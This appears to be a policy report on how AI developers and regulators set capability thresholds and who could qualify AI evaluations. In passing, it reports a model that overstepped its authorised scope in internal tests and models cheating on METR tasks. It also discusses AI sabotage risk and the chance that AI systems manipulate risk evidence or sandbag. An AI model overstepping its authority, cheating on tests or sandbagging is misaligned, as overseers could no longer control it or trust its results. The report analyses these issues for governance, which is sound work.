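| Results | 3 of 10 finished, 22 steps on average, and a list of missing defences | The score that counts, who checks the successes, and the uses that the result cannot support |

One verified success by a model that the public can use, or soon will, could be enough to prompt new advice, and a failure would change nothing. A bigger gap in the evidence is how well results on one network predict results on others. A companion publication from NIST, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions, and recommends a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty. The method needs many tasks, and in May 2026 AISI had only two simulated networks, too few to calculate how well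 a model would do on a third.

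## Developers' own capability thresholds

Government testers give most of their findings to the developer, which then decides what to do. Many developers have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

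Companies write their own capability thresholds and pick the tests, even though state laws can penalise a company for breaking its own framework and the EU code requires signatories to define tiers of risk.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

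| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, vetted exemptions and rewards for finding ways round the filters |
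| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the likeliest threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example while working inside an AI company | Report on the AI's abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors it |
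| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish the findings with outside review |

The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. At the CB-2 level, for example, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal the model or reliably bypass its safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

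The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

Anthropic does not name the evaluations that would show a model has crossed a threshold. Its earlier policy specified tests in advance, but in 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

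Those reasons also count against qualifying any evaluation, though less strongly where a qualified test is only one part of a wider assessment, because the company could still add newer tests. But Anthropic's flexibility prevents outsiders from knowing beforehand which result would count, or afterwards whether the company changed its standard to suit a model.

### The pledge to pause

According to Semafor, Anthropic's old policy was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

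The company now promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated research threshold.

In the first case, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too.

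No test of Anthropic's own model could therefore trigger a promised delay by itself. Someone would also have to assess its competitors' models and, in the second case, their safeguards, usually without access to either.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, defends the change by arguing that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises on paper that it won't follow in practice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, who objects that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

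Calvin also objects to Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker than the scaling policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Anthropic's policy confirms that the company handles laws such as California's SB 53 separately. A test mentioned only in the scaling policy might therefore have no legal force.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

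OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed.

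OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version yet.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations followed by a wider assessment, which ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. On 17 April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

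The April update also raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups or other non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack analysis. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly.

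A qualified evaluation would suit the lower levels at Google DeepMind and the High level at OpenAI better than the top levels. Reaching these lower thresholds triggers preparation and extra safeguards, so a false alarm does little harm, and a missed capability could still be detected before it reaches the top level.

### From "cannot rule out" to "reached"

OpenAI had rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It based this on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments.

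On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without human direction. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with much stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

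A test can show that a model broke into certain systems with certain tools. OpenAI's staff had to judge whether those systems were well protected, how many systems counted as "many", and whether testers had given the model the right tools. They also had to decide how much doubt justified "cannot rule out".

Suppose the test consisted of 20 well-protected systems, representative of all such systems, and "many" meant at least half. With about 95 per cent confidence, a model that broke into 5 or fewer would be below the threshold and one that broke into 15 or more would be above it. Results from 6 to 14 would be inconclusive. A context of use could set both boundaries in advance and attach a different action to each, with precautions starting at 6 break-ins.

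In response to its finding, OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

The evaluation was only one cause of the pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the stronger safeguards to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face attack in July, which involved another model. Outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI would have paused because of the test results alone.

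AISI's later tests make a false positive look unlikely. But its hardest simulated network had no human defenders, so Astra's success there does not show whether it can break into "many well-protected systems".

### What biology tests could show about Opus 5.5

In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2, the one for novel weapons.

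The first finding changed little, because at that level Anthropic plans to maintain protections it already uses. The second mattered more, because if it was a false negative, Anthropic would not have extended its protections to the uses that a well-funded weapons team would need.

CB-2 is also much harder to test. Its definition involves a team that has perhaps millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates, and that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. The baseline is a world in which the best AI models date from 2023. No one can responsibly run the team's whole project as a test, but testers can give a model separate pieces of it, such as a design problem or a question about laboratory methods, and have experts grade the answers. Staff must then judge whether a model that handles those pieces could replace the specialist on the whole project.

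CB-1 is easier to study experimentally, since researchers can recruit novices and give them harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind. One randomised trial did this with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it.

Those percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one person's success moved a group's result by more than a percentage point. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with AI to about 6 points better. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but its results are compatible with AI nearly doubling their success rate. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6 per cent.

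A developer could cite this trial as evidence that its model was below CB-1, and a critic could reply that it was too small to show that. A context of use would settle the argument beforehand by fixing the size of the difference that counts as "significant help" and the number of participants needed to exclude it. It would also have to fix:

- the participants' training and the time they get
- the help available to the group without AI, since a comparison with books alone would give a larger effect than one with a good search engine
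- the outcome, which could be completing the whole task or completing each step
- the model, its safeguards and the date

The choice of outcome has a big effect on a trial's cost. If most participants can finish some of the steps, a trial that scores each step needs far fewer people than one that scores only final success. But help with early steps matters less if nearly everyone fails at the last one, so someone would have to show that progress through the steps predicts final success.

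A trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about a model from September 2026, and a new trial might not finish before that model is out of date.

### Doubling the pace of AI research

One way to cross Anthropic's fourth threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the previous rate of progress in AI capabilities. It must compare the new rate with the one it would expect without much AI help, and with the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without such help. AI must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even faster progress.

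In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A company that doubled its pace would fit two such years into one and gain 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

Measuring this has been difficult from the start. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report included internal monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey about employees' use of the models. By September, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more,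 according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which shows how much productivity and progress can differ.

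The estimated rate of 1.9 is just under the threshold of 2, but the interval includes values on both sides. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 per cent chance that the true rate is above 2, so the benchmark scores alone could not have settled whether the threshold was crossed. In Anthropic's example, the estimate corresponds to a yearly gain of about 65-fold, and the interval to between 27-fold and about 470-fold.

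Staff therefore had to judge it, and they reached different conclusions within a short time:

- In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of 15 July. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.
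- On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.
- On 9 November, it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which in its view had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

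Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected research. A medicines regulator would still find this an odd use of a measuring tool, because Anthropic says the finding rested on its expectations of future models and its overall pace, not on what its current models had done.

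Outsiders could not repeat the analysis either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a fair reason, so any body qualifying such a measure would need the same access as METR and permission to publish enough for others to trust it.

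Crossing the threshold made outside review compulsory for risk reports with important redactions and made the two conditional promises to delay applicable, but it did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a blog post that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He described the postponement as a proactive step, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The post recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

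### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

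This is the clearest case in which a developer's tests kept a model from the public. The tests measured behaviour, which OpenAI's High and Critical levels do not cover, rather than dangerous capability. They showed that the model sometimes exceeded its authority, and OpenAI's staff judged that it did so too often. The company has not published the rate or the limit.

A limit would be hard to set because an acceptable rate depends on how many people use the model. A model that oversteps once in 1,000 tasks and does a million tasks a day oversteps about 1,000 times a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 tasks in a row in which the model didn't overstep, and the model would have to behave in those tasks as it does in real use.

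OpenAI has since introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before outside release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviews give a behaviour test a definite place in the decision, which the framework's capability levels did not. A qualifying body could standardise the test tasks and how breaches are counted well before anyone agreed on a limit.

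### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts, looks like a good basis for a threshold on autonomous work. Anthropic once used a similar measure, a set of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Presumably the lowest figure counts those attempts as failures and the highest counts them as successes. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and the two larger ones far exceed its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

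The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for a model that could do a 40-hour working week on its own, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold under one scoring rule and above it under the others. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results and still report its score truthfully.

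How to score cheating depends on the decision. An evaluation of how much honest work a model can do should count cheating as failure. Leaving those attempts out would bias the result, because the model may cheat mostly on tasks it cannot otherwise do. For a hacking threshold, some cheating could be evidence of danger, since a model that breaks into the scoring system has demonstrated a relevant skill.

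A context of use would therefore have to define cheating and specify how to score it. It should also state the longest time horizon that the test can measure and how to treat results above it. A result of "at least 16 hours" would show that a model had passed a 10-hour threshold, but not whether it had passed a 40-hour one.

### The developer as its own judge

Outside medicine, these company decisions are the closest to the FDA's, at least in how they use evaluations. A named decision-maker has said in advance which findings will lead to which safeguards, and has then applied the safeguards after such a finding. OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. By contrast, the European Commission does not seem to have designated any model on the basis of a benchmark, and the state laws let a developer release a model regardless of its test results.

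Developers also have advantages over outside testers. They can test a model during training, compare it with versions nobody else has seen, and act within days.

The objection is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what to do about the result. Anthropic reworded its automated research threshold in April and July 2026, after rewriting the whole policy in February. The rewording doesn't seem to have helped it avoid the threshold, since it declared the threshold met in November. But EMA would not have let PathAI change the definition of a fibrosis stage while the agency was reviewing AIM-NASH.

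Incentives can also work in more than one direction. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay a product, so a company may prefer weak elicitation. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the resulting risk was small. But a finding that AI is speeding up research might appeal to investors, and Anthropic announced such a finding nine days before its shares were due to start trading. The timing does not show bad faith, because a company that expected to cross the threshold would have been wrong to omit that expectation from a prospectus.

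The people who judge the evidence also depend on the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders have no good way to find out whether such a reorganisation weakened the testing.

Anthropic's policy partly protects against this. Its outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements, as METR did. Each year another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. METR's review of the July models appeared in November, so it could not have affected decisions about them.

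Leaving the tests inside the company could also let AI systems tamper with the evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that, once AI can automate much of the company's research, AI systems may do much of the work behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A model could then pass its test without sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

The objection is strong enough that a company's acceptance of its own test should not count as qualification, however good the test. Evaluations could still be useful here. For example, if an outside authority qualified a hacking test for OpenAI's "cannot rule out" decision, OpenAI could still choose its own safeguards, but it could no longer choose the scoring rule after seeing the score. The gain would be smaller for the CB-2 and research speed-up thresholds, where the decision depends mostly on judgement rather than test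 results.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei (2026) proposes going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. A regulator with that power would have to defend its choice of test against a company that wanted to release its model.

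## Who could act as the qualifying authority

A regulator that could block a model's release would be in much the same position as FDA. FDA both qualifies tools and makes the decisions that rely on them, so a company that uses AIM-NASH in a trial knows that the agency that qualified the software will also judge the drug.

The agency that qualifies an evaluation doesn't have to be the one that makes the regulatory decision. In Europe, the EMA qualifies tools and assesses medicines, but the European Commission grants the licence. A qualification is still useful if the decision-maker has agreed in advance to accept the evaluation's result.

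### Five tests

FDA's position suggests five tests for an authority that qualifies AI evaluations:

- Power over the decision. The authority must make the decision that relies on the evaluation, or have a firm commitment from whoever makes it.
- Technical skill. Its staff must be able to find faults that the test's developers missed, such as the router error in AISI's Zero Energy network. This will often mean running the test themselves.
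- Access to models. FDA can judge a biopsy tool mostly from the applicant's data, because next year's livers will resemble this year's. An AI authority has to keep trying the test on new models, preferably including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards.
- Independence from developers. The authority should not need money, jobs or favours from the companies whose models the test will judge.
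- Quick withdrawal. AISI's simulated networks show that models can outgrow a test within months. If withdrawing a qualification takes a year, an outdated test could keep its official status for longer than it was useful.

Access and independence conflict when access is voluntary, because a company can stop sharing its models with an authority whose judgements it dislikes. None of the obvious candidates does well on all five tests.

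| Candidate | Power over a decision | Technical skill | Access to models | Independence from developers | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Strong, under the AI Act | Partly borrowed from outside experts | A legal right, for certain purposes | Good | Days or months, depending on the legal form |
| CAISI (US) | None | High, but few staff | Voluntary | Good, though exposed to politics | Quick, if it may publish |
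| AISI (UK) | None | High | Voluntary | Good, apart from its need for access | Quick |
| International network | None | High | Only through its members | Good | Slow, because members must agree |
| Standards bodies | Indirect | Mixed | None | Companies help to write the standards | Slow |
| Private bodies recognised by California | None | Varies | By contract | Their clients may pay them | Depends on the state agency |

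### The AI Office and its advisers

The AI Office comes closest to FDA's position. It supervises providers and is part of the Commission, which designates systemic-risk models and can add benchmarks to the rules for designating them. But the AI Act does not seem to contain an equivalent of section 507, so a team that had built a good hacking test would have no right to apply for its acceptance, and the Office would have no deadline to respond.

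The Commission could still accept a test, and the legal form would affect how quickly it could withdraw that acceptance. A delegated act would give the test the firmest status, but removing the test would require another delegated act, with three to six months for objections. Guidelines have less legal force because they don't bind the courts, but the Commission could remove a test from them as soon as it found a fault. Guidelines are therefore better for a test that may become obsolete within a year.

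A qualification would also partly address Martino Lena's complaint about providers' control over definitions, because the Office would set at least one definition itself.

Much of the expertise would come from outside the Office. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission has appointed 60 people to the Scientific Panel, with experience in areas including frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. The panel advises on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, so giving an opinion on whether a test is good enough would fit its remit. Members serve for two years, so a case as slow as PathAI's at FDA would come before three successive panels unless the Commission reappointed them.

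A separate Advisory Forum advises on standards and the practical difficulties of applying the Act. Its members come from universities, civil society and industry, and the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats. The forum could report how a proposed test would work in practice, but it should not decide whether the evidence is good enough, because companies sit on it.

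The Joint Research Centre could rerun the tests, but it too has relied on outsiders. The European Commission (2025) describes all six studies in its collection on general-purpose models as external. One of them, the proposal for a benchmark basket, included a faulty result for DeepSeek-R1, which shows why someone other than a test's proposers should rerun it.

Vanschoren's review of safety benchmarks, published by the Joint Research Centre, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability-based triggers with safety benchmarks for particular kinds of harm. An authority that adopted it would have to qualify both capability tests and safety benchmarks, and the safety benchmarks are much less mature.

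The Office is the only candidate that can make a provider give it access to a model. Article 92 grants this power, though trying out a new test may not be a purpose the article allows. The Office could instead try the test during an evaluation it had other reasons to run, or use released models like any other customer. Customers usually can't get a version without safeguards, so a validation study based on released models might mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

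### The American and British institutes

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. Observers rate its technical staff among the best in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. CAISI has no legal authority over any decision about a model.

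The White House can control CAISI, although developers don't. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements. Qualification depends on publication, so CAISI cannot qualify evaluations while the June ban on publishing its assessments lasts.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. An earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have moved CAISI elsewhere within the Commerce Department and had it license the private organisations that audit models. Some lawmakers would prefer to move it to another department, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth. If CAISI stays in a department that promotes sales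 of American AI, it might be slow to qualify a test that delays releases.

Transformer's comparison of AISI with CAISI puts AISI's budget at a little under $90 million. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. That gives AISI influence inside the British government, but an evaluation has to be qualified for a particular decision. The clearest British example of such a decision so far is the NCSC's security advice, which nobody has to follow.

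Losing access to models is the greater danger for AISI. If it qualified a strict test and a developer responded by withholding its next model, AISI could no longer check whether the test still worked. It would be safer as a technical reviewer for an authority with its own legal right of access, such as the AI Office. AISI would report whether a test gave consistent results and what flaws it had found, and the Office would decide whether to accept the test.

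### Networks and standards committees

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had ten members in early 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has no power over any model. So far its members have agreed on method, including some of what a qualification package would need. According to UK AISI, they agree that evaluators reporting results should describe each evaluation separately, explain how they drew out the model's abilities, estimate their uncertainty and state the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow.

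The network would be most useful for replication. Two of its institutes could run a candidate test separately on the same model and publish both scores. An authority could then see how much the result depends on who runs the test. The network's joint exercises have mostly not measured this.

Standards committees have more legal influence than the network, at least in Europe. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a European harmonised standard (one the Commission has requested from the official standards bodies) is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. If such a standard contained a specific test, providers that used the test would get much of the benefit a drug company gets from a qualified tool.

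No such standard exists yet for systemic-risk models. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the joint AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC is working mainly on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up that work, aiming to publish by late 2026. If even the accelerated process takes more than a year, a committee is poorly suited to keeping a hacking test up to date. It could sensibly standardise methods that change slowly, such as how testers record attempts, count refusals and report uncertainty.

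### Private verifiers in California

California has chosen to recognise private organisations through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the country and says it takes effect on 1 January.

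*SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating organisations to assess AI companies, and procedures for suspending them, by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show that they have suitable staff, can assess risks and can manage conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The full text is on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page.

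An applicant must also submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it intends to use. State officials will therefore see the tests, but they will designate only the organisation. If a successful applicant lists a benchmark, the law does not make that benchmark acceptable for other organisations.

The consequences are slight. No developer has to hire a designated organisation, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, evidence that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. This provision is the closest California comes to qualification. If the agency identified a standard that included a particular test, developers would know in advance that a court could consider an audit based on that standard, though a judge might well have admitted the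 audit anyway.

Earlier drafts would have gone further, according to the successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page. In the first, the attorney general would have recognised private bodies that certified AI models, and certification would have given the developer a defence against injury claims. Legislators softened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then dropped the presumption. Another draft would have created a state commission that resembled a qualifying authority much more than anything in the enacted law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written the standards for assessing models, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice.

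*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) applies to "covered" audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. An auditor must file the standards it uses and its basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid, but may redact trade secrets. Every audit report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access. An agency that wanted to qualify tests later could learn a lot from those filings.

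The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. This is fair to the auditor but slow if the problem is a faulty test. The law has no procedure for telling every registered auditor to stop using a particular benchmark.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis put the cost of running an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year. That is between a third and two-thirds of CAISI's current funding, for a register that tests no models. Demand may also be low at first, because only Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois requirement takes effect on the same day as California's deadline for its designation criteria. An Illinois developer could choose an organisation designated by California, if California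 had designated any by then.

### Approving testers and approving tests

The California laws provide for approving people and organisations, whereas the FDA qualifies instruments. Both can be necessary, because even a skilled evaluator can use a poor test, and someone unskilled can spoil a good one by setting a token limit too low.

If an authority approved only evaluators, and not the tests they use, developers could choose the evaluator likely to give them the lowest score. Suppose that equally competent evaluators would give the same model different scores, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, because each prefers its own tools and scoring rules. A developer that could predict which of three approved evaluators would score its model lowest would get a result about four points below the average. If the model were close to a regulatory threshold, those four points could free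 the developer from a duty. A qualified test with fixed tools and scoring would reduce the differences between evaluators, and so the gain from choosing among them.

The AI Office has started by working on how to qualify evaluators. On 15 July 2026 it held a workshop on what outside organisations need when a provider hires them under the code of practice. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it chose took part. In the European Commission's October report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office says it wants a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant subject, have the skills to assess systemic risk and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the proposal overall but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria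 on financial and management independence. The Office says the report reflects its current view, which may change.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excludes from this scoring system the requirements for Scientific Panel members and for the experts whom the Commission may appoint to run its own evaluations. The system would therefore rate the people whom companies hire, while other rules would cover those who check the companies.

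A second workshop, in January 2027, will deal with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders given long-term, employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, the Office asks whether public tiers for such evaluators would be useful and who could grade them, naming itself as a possible grader. It also asks how to credit work that confidentiality agreements keep secret, how long evaluators should stay, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings.

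Nothing comparable seems to exist for tests. The AI Office has not published a scoring system for evaluations or asked who could grade them. The code defines rigour in general terms, and NIST and the international network offer advice, but nobody checks particular tests against that advice and publishes the result. Some of the questions would apply to tests almost unchanged. An authority could grade a hacking test by the evidence behind it. For example, one tier could be for tests that justify only a closer look, and another for tests strong enough to support a finding against a provider.

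Independence rules for evaluators are also still weak. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The Forum, an industry group of outside evaluators, also has a longer standard, AEF-1.

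In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has large gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard is lenient about relatives. He imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity, which is also an investor's. During the evaluation, the sister, who still works at the company, offers him a well-paid job there.

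AB 1405 would address part of this. It bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during an audit and from assigning anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could start work there within days of finishing.

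Bak-Coleman's most difficult objection is that an evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of getting access again. Rules about shares and salaries can't remove that incentive, which is a good reason to have a public body accept the tests, even if private evaluators run them. The evaluator would then have less freedom to soften the method, though it might still not apply it thoroughly.

### Accepting another country's test

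A developer that sells in many countries would not want to have the same test qualified separately in each. Medicines regulators haven't solved this problem. The EMA and FDA reviewed AIM-NASH separately and accepted it ten months apart.

Christoph argues that regulators elsewhere should be able to use an evaluation report written for the AI Office. He would require a standard summary that gives the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the types of hazard covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the evidence met its own standard without paying for a second evaluation. Only the reporting would be uniform, so testers could still use different methods. Christoph also wants the Commission to endorse minimum conditions for evaluators, building on AEF-1, and to design an accreditation procedure that a new evaluator could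 complete in six months.

His argument works best for countries that mainly import AI, as he acknowledges. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer to pay more and build their own testers. A common approach has some political support, at least in general terms. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). SB 813 also requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports that a company prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, if they also meet California's.

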